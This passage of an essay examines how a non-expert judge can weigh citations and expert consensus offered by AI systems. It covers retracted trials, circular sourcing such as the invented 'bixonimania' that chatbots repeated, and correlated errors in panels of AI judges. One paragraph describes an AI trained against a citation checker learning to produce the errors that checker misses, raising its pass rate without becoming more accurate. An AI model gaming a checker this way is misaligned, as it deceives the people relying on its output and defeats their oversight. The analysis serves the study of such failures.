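Databases do much better, though they vary. In a 2021 comparison, *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article*, PubMed labelled all 150 of the retracted articles it held, while Scopus labelled 73 of 146 and Web of Science 82 of 138. In 2026 the open index OpenAlex flagged 392 of 397. Yet other works had cited 53 per cent of those 397 papers a year or more after their retraction. According to *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science*, over 94 per cent of such late citations in biomedicine give no sign that the citing author knew of the retraction.

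Retracted trials also remain in systematic reviews, which pool the results of many trials. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced them in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, they found 1,330 retracted trials in 847 reviews, and removing those trials would have changed the statistical significance of 16 per cent of the affected analyses. The same article cites separate research in which only 5 per cent of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. A judge who looks up a review and finds no retraction may still be relying on a retracted trial.

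A clean record may also mean only that nobody has investigated. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* cites an analysis of more than 500 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, 73 of which contained false data. Several systematic reviews concluded that the drug ivermectin reduced deaths from COVID-19, but they included trials that seem to have been partly or wholly fabricated. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* reports that the data file for one of these trials contained repeating blocks of data. Without the suspect trials, the evidence no longer supported a clear benefit. The usual quality assessments would not have caught the problem, because they examine a trial's methods without checking that the trial took place.

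Even a real and honest trial may be out of date or concern the wrong people. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) lists a study's design, age and population among the things a reader must weigh before acting on it. Weighing them takes a specialist's time, so a judge who is not a specialist has to trust one.

### A false claim with a perfect citation

Suppose the first AI makes a more careful claim, that adults can take 5 milligrams of the preservative per kilogram of body weight daily for twelve weeks without ill effects. It cites the trial of 240 volunteers and quotes a sentence from page 6: "No participant reported ill effects at any visit."

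The lookup finds the article in three databases, with the right authors, journal and year. The text search finds the sentence on page 6, where the authors report their own results. The dose, trial length and kind of volunteer all match the claim, so a strict reader would agree that the passage supports it. Every check so far has given the correct answer.

But 31 volunteers had severe headaches, and someone at the trial site left the headaches out of the records, so the claim is false. The article has no retraction notice because nobody outside the site knows. An expert could ask for the original data, but a file missing 31 complaints may look ordinary. To find the error, someone would have to ask the volunteers or the nurses and then decide whether to believe them.

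### Trusting the tools

The earlier checks involve trust too. The judge believes the trial exists because Crossref lists it, and Crossref lists it because a publisher registered it. The judge also relies on people to report retractions. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* explains that Crossref combines publishers' reports with records from Retraction Watch, a project that two journalists began as a blog in 2010. If a retraction is missing from both sources, the judge will not find it.

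Using a model to check citations gives the judge more to take on trust. The judge trusts the model because it did well on a test, and trusts the test because people labelled the examples. The checking would never end if every source had to be confirmed by another. CiteAudit also relies on its own past verdicts. It immediately accepts a reference that is similar enough to one it has already verified, so an early mistake could be repeated many times.

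One reply is that a judge can stop checking when they reach a few heavily tested tools. Nobody can investigate every author an AI might cite, but a judge can learn how often one database or program is wrong. This fits Elizabeth Fricker's view that a hearer needs evidence about the particular speaker, not about testimony in general. The judge can get some of this evidence first-hand by giving a lookup tool references to fifty books on their own shelf and fifty invented ones, then counting its mistakes without needing anyone else to vouch for the books.

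The reply works well for lookups and quotation matches, because these have definite answers that anyone with the work in hand can confirm, and an error found by one user can be fixed for everyone. But wide use alone is not enough. Someone also needs to have tested the tool on the particular question the judge is asking. Scopus and Web of Science were both established products when the 2021 comparison found so many retractions unlabelled.

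A checker that tests whether a source supports a claim may do well on test examples but worse on new cases. Goo and colleagues set a checker's threshold to catch 90 per cent of unsupported citations, and it did so on examples like those used to set the threshold. Those examples were easy because the wrong passages had little to do with the claims. On harder examples, where the passage was on the right topic but did not support the claim, the checker caught only 37 per cent at the same threshold. Resetting the threshold with examples from the new setting restores the 90 per cent guarantee, but people have to label those examples first, and the checker then sends more citations for review.

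The reply hardly helps with soundness. Researchers can measure how often a tool detects false trials only if they know which trials are false, and they know this only about trials already exposed. A tool could recognise all of those and still miss the deleted headaches.

When people rely on only a few tools, an AI may also learn to get past them. If training rewards an AI for citations that pass a particular checker, it may learn to produce the kinds of errors that checker misses, such as citing a real paper on the right topic that doesn't quite support the claim. Its pass rate would then rise without its citations becoming more accurate. The checker's old test results would not show the change, so people would have to keep checking some of the accepted citations by hand.

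## Reference works, circular sourcing and the miscounting of sources

A judge who cannot tell whether a trial was sound may look for other sources that agree with it. Suppose an encyclopedia, a review article and a health website all list 5 milligrams per kilogram as the safe daily dose of the preservative, and all three took the figure from the trial of 240 volunteers. The judge still has only one trial, though it looks like three confirmations, and none of the three sources mentions the headaches that the trial left out. This is circular sourcing, in which sources that seem to confirm one another all trace back to one origin, sometimes to the claim itself.

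### Why judges use reference works

Reference works save a lot of reading. A judge with one free afternoon can read a review of a drug but not the hundreds of papers behind it. Editors and referees have also removed some of the errors. If John Hardwig is right about experts, a layperson who relies on a good review acts more rationally than one who tries to write their own.

Reviews are short because they leave things out, often including how their claims were established. An encyclopedia entry might give the safe dose and cite a review, which cites an earlier review, which cites the trial. The entry may then omit the twelve-week limit and the fact that all the volunteers were healthy.

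Some copying does not show in the references. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes authors who learn about a study from an intermediate paper but cite only the original. If the intermediate paper misdescribed the study, the new paper repeats the mistake, and its authors appear to have read the study themselves.

### How the coati became an aardvark

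A short false statement on Wikipedia about the coati, a relative of the raccoon, ended up with a newspaper citation supporting it.

1. In July 2008 a 17-year-old student, Dylan Breves, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati to say that the animal was also known as the Brazilian aardvark, according to a book quoted in Wiktionary's *Brazilian aardvark*. He had no basis for the name, but the edit stayed.
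2. In June 2010 four British newspapers reported on exotic animals living wild in Britain. *The Independent* described the coati as "also known as the Brazilian aardvark", and the *Daily Express*, *Metro* and *The Daily Telegraph* used the name too.
3. Wikipedia's editors came to cite a newspaper article as the source for the name.
4. Other writers adopted it, including the authors of works published by the universities of Chicago and Cambridge. When a coati escaped in 2013, a local paper's headline announced a "Brazilian aardvark on the loose in Marlow".
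5. In May 2014 *The New Yorker* told the story. The next day an editor on Wikipedia's discussion page asked others not to restore the name "without reference to pre-2008 sources".

A reader who checked the newspaper citation would have found an article that contained the words and supported the claim. To discover the problem, the reader would have had to ask where the journalist got the name. Finding the other three newspapers would not have helped much. All four placed the animals in Cumbria, so the journalists were probably working from the same report.

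Another person on the discussion page objected that people on the internet were now calling coatis Brazilian aardvarks, so the article should include the name and explain its origin. The objection is reasonable, because a made-up name becomes a real one if enough people use it.

In 2009 somebody wrote in the Wikipedia article on the Casio F-91W watch that it was released in 1991, and the BBC repeated the date in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed that the year was 1989, but editors found the error hard to remove because the BBC is usually reliable. The correct date returned only after an American television station reported on the problem in 2019.

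### How selective citation builds authority

Specialists who cite one another can give a scientific claim the same kind of false support. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examines a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, searched PubMed for every English-language paper up to October 2007 that addressed the claim. He found 242 papers, with 675 relevant citations between them. He classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and identified which papers contained data on patients' muscles.

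Four of the papers with data, all from one laboratory, became authorities for the claim. Two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in all. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres.

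The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so the laboratory's reputation does not explain the difference. One of those two was never cited again by the laboratory's own members.

Reviews made the imbalance much larger. Greenberg counted citation paths, chains of papers in which each cites the next. If one review cites four data papers and ten later papers cite the review, 40 paths run from the later papers to the data. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, but supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. One review lay on 63 per cent of all paths, and four reviews by a single research group lay on 95 per cent. Four papers chosen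 at random would have lain on about 8 per cent.

All the evidence in the 220,553 citation paths comes from the few data papers at their ends. A reader could follow any of these paths through the literature and come away thinking that the claim was well supported.

Some authors also misreported their sources. One study had found none of the relevant protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited it as confirming the claim, and these citations led to 7,848 citation paths. Another paper had suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the statement that the deposits do come first, although no new experiment had established this.

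Greenberg did not test the claim experimentally, so his study does not show that it is false. He worked on muscle disease and chose this claim because it was important to patients, so his results cannot show how common such distortion is. Sorting citations takes judgement, though a second researcher checked the extracted text and citations for 17 per cent of the papers, including all those with data. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same pattern in research on removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. In a network built from 51 follow-up studies, a paper that questioned whether the surgery works received only two citations.

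Greenberg also simulated what would have happened if every author who made a supportive claim had acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities. His conclusion that belief in the claim would have been evenly balanced goes a little too far, because he measures authority by citation patterns rather than the quality of the data. The simulation shows that attention would have been divided, but specialists who read both sets of papers might still have favoured one side.

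Authors can cite selectively without meaning to mislead. *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a published lecture, describes how the lecturer used to cite three twin studies that found a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. For a year or two she left out a 2005 study with very different results, although she knew its findings well and had collaborated with its authors. She noticed the omission only when she was writing a review.

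### New loops through AI-written text

Language models add new ways for a claim to seem independently confirmed. A model writes something false, and a person publishes it in a web page or paper. A model with web search then finds and cites it, and another writer repeats the model's answer. The audit by Zhao and colleagues suggests there is plenty of material for such loops. Models also tend to reword what they read, which makes copying harder to recognise.

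Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested how easily a false claim gets into this loop. She invented bixonimania, a condition of the skin around the eyes supposedly caused by looking at screens. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024. The name of the preprints' lead author translates as "lying loser". In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says the text also thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and stated that the whole paper was made up.

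Futurism reports that within weeks, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were presenting the disease as real. Developers seldom train and release a new model that fast, so the chatbots probably found the pages through web search. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms to a chatbot, it first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she ruled these out and mentioned screens. A planted source may have the most influence on obscure questions like this, because few genuine pages address them.

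Three researchers in India then cited the preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted it, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Osmanovic Thunström says that the *Cureus* paper made chatbots more inclined to treat the condition as real. This is plausible, but she describes no controlled comparison. It is also unclear whether the three researchers got the reference from an AI. If they found it themselves, the circular sourcing was partly due to human carelessness.

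Circular sourcing can occur without a human author when AI writes the encyclopedia. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that GPT-5.2, then a recent OpenAI model, had cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia generated by Elon Musk's company xAI. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* mentions answers about the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company and about the British historian Richard Evans. *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* (Rahul M, 2026) says the citations appeared mainly on obscure or sensitive subjects. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 Faces Questions Over Grokipedia Citations in Responses*.

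These tests show that one company's model can cite another's output, but not how often it does so or how often the cited text is wrong. Judges can take a statement's origin into account when they see the link to Grokipedia, but not when they read the statement in an article that leaves out the link.

False references can also spread from a prestigious document. In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI to serve customers. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero examined the report's 45 citations and judged only five accurate. Another 28 were altered versions of real sources, usually with a reworded title, and the other 12 were too vague or faulty to trace. GPTZero sells detection software, but The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* says the *Financial Times* verified the errors.

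A wrong title may do little harm if the source exists and supports the claim. GPTZero found likely sources for 33 of the citations, but judged that only 12 supported what KPMG had written, seven partly supported it and 14 did not support it. For example, KPMG claimed that a Japanese railway company used AI agents, but cited a 2019 press release that did not mention AI. In another source, the "agents" were human employees.

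KPMG withdrew the report, according to *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies*. By then trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered the report, and GPTZero had found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. Someone who read one of its claims in a trade magazine and then asked a chatbot about it could have counted them as two sources when both relied on the same report.

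### How much copied sources are worth

The effect of this mistake is easy to calculate. Suppose a judge starts at even odds that the preservative is safe, and three sources say that it is. Each, on its own, is as reliable as the source in the earlier example, with a likelihood ratio of 9 (90 per cent to 10 per cent).

If the three are independent, the judge multiplies the ratios:

9 × 9 × 9 = 729

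If the three sources are independent, the odds are 729 to 1, so the judge should be 99.9 per cent confident. If the second and third sources copied the first, they would have agreed with it whether it was right or wrong, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds are then 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. A judge who mistakes the copies for independent sources expects to be wrong about once in 730 such cases but is wrong once in ten.

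Often the judge doesn't know whether a source copied. Suppose each of the two later sources has an even chance of having copied the first and otherwise reached its own conclusion. Since the first source said "safe", a copier is certain to say "safe" too. The chance that a later source agrees is therefore:

- if the preservative is safe, ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.95;
- if it is not safe, ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55.

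Each later source multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.73, instead of 9. The final odds are 9 × 1.73 × 1.73, or about 27 to 1. The same method works for other chances of copying.

| Chance that each later source copied | Factor each one adds | Odds after all three | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 729 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 4.79 | 206 to 1 | 99.5% |
| 50% | 1.73 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% |
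| 90% | 1.09 | 10.7 to 1 | 91.4% |
| 100% | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

Even a 10 per cent chance of copying cuts the odds that the claim is true by more than two thirds. At 50 per cent, about four later sources add as much support as one independent source.

Copies of a claim can never be better evidence than the original source. If that source is an AI trained to convince, whose answers have a likelihood ratio of 1, a judge who starts at 50 per cent should still be at 50 per cent after seeing a thousand faithful copies of its answer.

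A source that checks claims before repeating them provides stronger evidence than one that merely copies them. Suppose an encyclopedia's editors repeat every true claim they see but drop half of the false ones. A claim's appearance in the encyclopedia then has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.5, or 2, which multiplies the original source's ratio. This is a good reason to prefer a carefully edited reference work to a website that reprints anything. The encyclopedia also still counts as evidence after a reader learns where it got the claim.

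Sources can also share an error without copying one another. Greenberg criticises the four supportive papers for using reagents that could not reliably distinguish β amyloid from the larger protein it comes from. If this flaw caused a false result in one paper, it could have done so in all four. Experiments by other laboratories, using different reagents, would have provided more independent evidence.

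### Tracing a claim to its origin

A judge can often check whether sources copied one another by tracing the claim's provenance, meaning where it came from and who passed it on. For each source, the judge looks up what it cites for that claim, then what that work cites, until the trail reaches somebody who observed or measured something. The judge then counts the separate observations. Someone who traced a supportive review in Greenberg's network this way would have ended at a few papers from one laboratory.

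Software could make it easier to trace a claim to its evidence. *Micropublications* proposes a standard way of recording claims in machine-readable form, with links to the data and methods that support them. A reader could then follow a claim through several papers without searching each one for the right sentence. Authors or curators would have to record the links, and they could link to the wrong evidence.

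If a source cites nothing, dates and odd details can help show where it got its claim. Wikipedia's editors asked for coati sources from before 2008 because those could not have copied the student's edit. In the KPMG case, the flawed report attributed to "KPMG research" a figure of 55 per cent for chief executives who ranked AI as their top investment priority. A KPMG survey published the same month gave 71 per cent for a very similar statement, and the previous year's figure was 64 per cent. A news article that gives 55 per cent therefore probably got it from the flawed report, even if it names no source.

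Tracing citations backwards finds only works that somebody cited. In the myositis case, it would usually have led to the four supportive papers and missed the six critical ones. To find the critical papers, a judge would have had to search separately for all experiments on the question, which reading a review was supposed to make unnecessary.

Nobody can trace a claim whose origin was never recorded. People could expose the coati error because Wikipedia keeps a dated public record of its edits. Without that record, an investigator in 2014 would have found newspaper articles from 2010, an encyclopedia entry that cited a newspaper, and nothing to show which came first. Journalists seldom say which encyclopedia they consulted, and a private conversation with a chatbot leaves no public record. Even after the investigation of the KPMG report, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists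 the AI system involved and the extent of its use as unconfirmed.

Finding no link between two sources is weak evidence that they are independent, because copying often leaves no trace. A source that predates the suspected origin is better evidence of independence, but it may have copied the same claim from something older.

The judge may then have to estimate the chance of copying. Depending on that estimate, three sources that give the preservative's safe dose without saying where they got it could justify any odds from 9 to 1 up to 729 to 1. If a wrong ruling could hurt people, it seems sensible to count them as one source until the judge finds a second set of measurements. A judge who applied this rule everywhere, though, would be too doubtful about well-established facts. Many chemists have independently measured the boiling point of ethanol, but an encyclopedia that gives the figure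 is unlikely to name any of them.

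## Expert consensus as evidence for someone who is not an expert

Few judges have time to trace a claim back to the original measurements, and many could not interpret them. Instead, a judge can ask what the experts think. This is harder when the experts disagree, or when the judge's only source for what they think is an AI.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who must choose between two rival experts. The novice has no opinion on the subject, or none firm enough to use in judging the experts. Goldman takes John Hardwig to hold that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind. He replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim may still have reasons to think that one expert has a better case than the other. He lists five kinds of evidence:

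1. the arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the rival's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. other experts' appraisals of the two, including formal credentials;
4. each expert's interests and biases;
5. each expert's track record.

A judge who hears two AIs argue about the preservative may face Goldman's problem twice, first in choosing between the AIs and then between the toxicologists they quote.

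### Which of the five an AI can fake

Goldman divides what experts say into esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check, and exoteric statements, which a novice can. Technical arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, so a novice can seldom assess them directly. But the novice can observe how the experts respond to each other. If one expert has an apparent answer to every point and the other never has one, Goldman counts this as inconclusive evidence that the first knows more. He gives much less weight to quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

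An AI can easily fake both signs. People who don't know a subject tend to run out of answers, but a language model can write a fluent reply to nearly any objection in seconds. The novice cannot tell whether the reply answers the objection.

Agreement and credentials are just as easy to fake when an AI reports them, since it takes one sentence to claim that most toxicologists agree, or that a named professor does. A judge can expose an invented professor fairly easily by asking the university. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because institutions award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. An AI's nearest equivalent to a credential is a test score, which similarly shows that its answers match the examiners', so the AI may also share their mistakes.

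Goldman says that if only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, a novice with nothing else to go on should trust the other. He cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have paid for reports on their more promising drugs. In AI debate, interests seldom help the judge choose between the debaters, since training rewards both for winning. They are more useful for assessing the experts whom the debaters quote, but an AI can hide a conflict of interest by not mentioning who paid for the research.

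Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can sometimes check answers they couldn't have judged when the expert gave them, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can assess it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can assess it) later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look. Similarly, a driver who cannot diagnose a fault can see whether the mechanic's repair works. An expert who repeatedly picks the right answer from thousands of possible ones is unlikely to be just lucky. Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally get such records. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the court to research two expert witnesses.

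An AI is easier to test than a human witness. A judge can give it hundreds of questions with known answers in an afternoon, so a record from the judge's own test is the hardest of the five kinds of evidence to fake. The AI's description of its own record is only more testimony. The test record covers only one version of the model and one kind of question. Some questions, such as whether a preservative harms people after forty years, will be answered too late for the judge to test anyone with them.

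A novice may also need some expertise to use Goldman's list. Someone who knows no toxicology may not know which specialists to count or whose credentials are relevant. This problem is serious for most of the list but less so for track records, because someone who knows nothing about mechanics can still see that a repaired car starts.

### Whether more experts mean more evidence

Goldman's second kind of evidence suggests a simple method, which is to count the experts on each side. He objects with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose expert X asserts a claim and expert Y agrees. The likelihood ratio of the two opinions together is:

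P(X asserts it | true) / P(X asserts it | false) × P(Y agrees | X asserts it, true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts it, false)

The bar means "given that". The first fraction is the weight of X's opinion, and the second is what Y adds. The second fraction is 1 for a blind follower, or any other source that merely copies. It is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 80 per cent of the time, provided the rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

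A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. This is the case if the second expert ran a separate experiment, or checked the first expert's reasons for flaws that the first had missed. Goldman thinks a novice can often presume that scientists are partly independent in this way, because they criticise one another. Near-unanimous agreement among them can then be good evidence. When scientists are more evenly divided, the count alone is weak evidence, because the smaller group may be more reliable and less dependent on a few leaders. Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

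The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may assume there is none. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often pick up views from the same third party. This concern applies even more to language models, which learn from much of the same text.

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of relying on the number of people who hold a view. (He is not the C. A. J. Coady who wrote *Testimony*.) Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his argument with a weather forecast. Sensible locals believe a forecaster whose record they know. They would repeat the forecast whether it was right or wrong, so they seem to be non-discriminating reflectors. Yet they may be good judges of forecasters even if they know nothing about forecasting,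 and their trust gives a newcomer a reason to believe the forecast.

Suppose, for example, that the newcomer thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90 per cent of the time) or useless (right half the time). If the newcomer had no view about tomorrow's weather, a forecast of cold should make them 70 per cent confident of cold. Now suppose a local believes the forecast, and locals are three times as likely to trust a good forecaster as a useless one. The chance that the forecaster is good rises to 75 per cent, and the newcomer's confidence in cold rises to 80 per cent.

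Coady is right that the local person's opinion adds evidence, but this does not refute Goldman's formula. A correct forecast is more likely than a wrong one to have come from a good forecaster, and local people are more likely to trust a good forecaster. From the newcomer's point of view, the local person is therefore more likely to agree with the forecast when it is right, as Goldman's formula requires. However many followers the forecaster has, their agreement cannot raise the newcomer's confidence above 90 per cent, because a good forecaster is right 90 per cent of the time.

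Coady sees some truth in Goldman's principle and uses economists' work on information cascades to explain it. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. If the first few make the same choice, the next person may reasonably go along with it despite private doubts, and so may everyone who follows. The thousandth person's choice is therefore reasonable but adds almost no evidence.

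Jennifer Lackey challenges the principle in another way. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* discusses her argument using a logic exam. Anna, Beth and Chad are equally good at logic. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives the opposite answer, and Chad copies Beth. Most people would say Chad's answer should not count. Lackey thinks it depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's answer, or first considered whether she was reliable, his dependence on her is "autonomous" and his agreement adds support. If he copied blindly, he was not forming beliefs rationally and so is not the equal of the other two, which is reason enough to ignore him. Lackey concludes that we don't need a general rule that dependent opinions count for nothing.

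Barnett replies convincingly to Lackey with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Dawn judges the sex of a chicken by its head movements, and millions of other people judge by its strut. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn says the chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should still think the two answers equally likely, because the millions have in effect made one observation.

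Barnett's rule is that a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. He acknowledges that the rule misses some worthless opinions. Suppose Chad rolls a die, gives the opposite of Beth's answer on a six, and otherwise copies her. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, but it adds nothing for anyone who has seen Beth's. Goldman's formula gives Chad's answer no additional weight, because he agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong.

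It is therefore most useful for a judge to ask, as Goldman does, how likely the second expert would have been to disagree if the first had been wrong. Lackey's distinction helps to answer this, since an expert who checks is more likely to notice a mistake. But the checking must be able to change the answer. Barnett points out that if Chad double-checks the answers he copies but never changes one, his agreement still adds nothing.

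Barnett also describes a student who asks three friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. The student may be more reliable than any one of the friends, but someone who has already heard all three learns nothing new from the student's answer. The same is true of an AI that accurately summarises expert opinion. It can save a judge a lot of reading, but the judge should not count it as another expert.

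### Panels of AI judges that make the same mistakes

Two judges can agree often without depending on each other. Barnett notes that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two thirds of the time. A better test of dependence is whether they make the same mistakes.

In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small language models as judges of whether a student model had correctly answered questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and the student's reasoning. The researchers then formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges, and each jury decided by majority vote.

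The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55 per cent of the time, and the best jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time. That gain of 0.06 percentage points is small enough to be chance. If the jury's three members had made mistakes independently, their majority would have been right about 97 per cent of the time.

Laddha and colleagues explain the result with a formula for how much the error of a jury varies:

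variance = (1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

If three judges are wrong equally often and their errors are uncorrelated, the variance of their average error is a third of a single judge's. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the variance is the same as a single judge's, and the extra two judges add nothing. Laddha and colleagues report that the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

The choice of judges probably contributed to this. All five came from two model families, Phi-4 and Qwen 3, so every jury of three had at least two members from the same family. A jury drawn from three families might have done better. Some of the shared mistakes may also have been errors by the program that decided which student answers were correct, because any mistake it made would make accurate judges appear wrong. The experiment shows that a unanimous vote of three AI judges can be little better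 evidence than one judge's opinion. But because the judges were small models and were given the correct answers, it does not show how much the errors of leading models overlap when they have no answer to compare with.

### How an appeal to consensus goes wrong

Even a real and independent consensus is no help if an AI describes it wrongly. Suppose an AI tells the judge that toxicologists agree the preservative is safe at 5 milligrams per kilogram a day. This could be wrong in several ways:

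- The AI has misreported the consensus. A committee voted seven to five that the dose was safe, and the AI wrote that experts agree.
- The consensus concerns a neighbouring claim. Toxicologists agree that the preservative does not cause cancer, but not that this dose is free of other harms.
- The consensus is out of date. Toxicologists did agree in 2010, but two later trials changed many of their minds.
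- The experts are invented. The AI names three toxicologists who do not exist.

A judge can guard against the first three by asking who agreed, to what exactly, and when. If the AI says which committee approved which dose, and in what year, the judge can look for the committee's report. Outdated agreement is a particular risk with a model that cannot search, because its training text may contain decades of papers supporting the old view and only a few supporting the new one.

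An AI could accurately quote three real toxicologists, link to their papers and call their view the consensus, even though most of the field disagrees with them. Checking each link might not reveal this. The judge would need a survey of the field, or a statement from a body that represents it, to see that the three were in the minority.

Invented experts can seem credible by being linked to a real organisation. In June 2026, Techdirt republished an account of one such case by Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online. Over two months, a site called News-USA Today, which has no connection with the newspaper *USA Today*, had quoted five invented EFF experts in its articles: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. After EFF tried to contact News-USA Today, the site published another article quoting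 an invented EFF executive director, Jared Cohen.

Richman describes the site as hallucinating or fabricating these people, but does not establish how it produced the articles. A reader who looked up EFF would have found a real, well-known organisation and might have stopped checking. An article's subject sometimes gave a clue that the expert was invented. One such expert appeared in an article about an Alabama family whose son had gone missing in Japan, an unlikely subject for a specialist in online rights.

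Six quotations from invented people are no evidence for the claims in them. Counting them as six experts would be a worse mistake than counting a guru's followers, because the followers at least repeat a real person's opinion. EFF could expose these inventions because it knows who works there. If an AI described an invented toxicologist as an independent consultant, the judge would have no employer to ask.

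## The judge's own background beliefs

A judge who has nobody to ask and no database to search, and so relies only on what they already know, still depends on testimony. Nearly all of that knowledge came from teachers, books and other people.

### Beliefs whose sources the judge has forgotten

A judge often cannot say which teacher or book a belief came from. Such a belief rests on testimony, because the judge accepted it on someone's word and later forgot whose.

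A judge who has forgotten the source of a belief can no longer apply the usual checks, though forgetting the source does not make the belief unreasonable. If the source was an article, the judge cannot look it up or ask who paid for it, and if the journal retracts it, the judge will not connect the notice with the belief.

A judge who has forgotten a source can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the judge once read a magazine article about the trial of 240 volunteers and now vaguely remembers that the preservative is harmless. When an AI cites the trial, the citation seems to confirm what the judge already thought. If the trial has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the judge was at even odds before reading the magazine, the odds should now be 9 to 1. A judge who counts the memory and the citation separately will put them at 81 to 1. This is circular sourcing within one person's memory,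 and the judge can't discover it by following references because the memory has none.

### How background beliefs protect and mislead

Background beliefs let a judge reject absurd claims quickly. Suppose an AI gives the safe daily dose of a preservative as 5 grams per kilogram of body weight instead of 5 milligrams. By that figure, a 70-kilogram adult could safely eat 350 grams of it a day. A judge can see that something is wrong without knowing toxicology, and a citation of ordinary quality shouldn't change their mind. Without such beliefs, the judge would have to investigate every absurd claim or accept whichever claim had the better reference.

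A false belief can keep a judge from accepting a true claim in the same way. Suppose the judge thinks that synthetic substances are usually harmful, and so gives the preservative a one in ten chance of being safe. An honest AI then presents evidence that it is safe, with a likelihood ratio of 9. The judge's odds that it is safe rise from 1:9 to 1:1, which leaves the judge undecided, although the same evidence would have made a neutral judge 90 per cent confident.

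A dishonest opponent could exploit this belief just by mentioning that the preservative is synthetic. Checking the statement would not help, because it is true. The opponent would not need jargon or any other rhetorical manipulation, because the judge's own belief would lead them to the conclusion the opponent wants.

### Judges with mainstream and sceptical views

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested debate on people with strong views about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 people whose beliefs matched the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles.

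Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence level. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer. The models had reference sources to cite. The analysis covered 448 sessions of each procedure.

| Judges | Procedure | Right before | Right after | Change (percentage points) |
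|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
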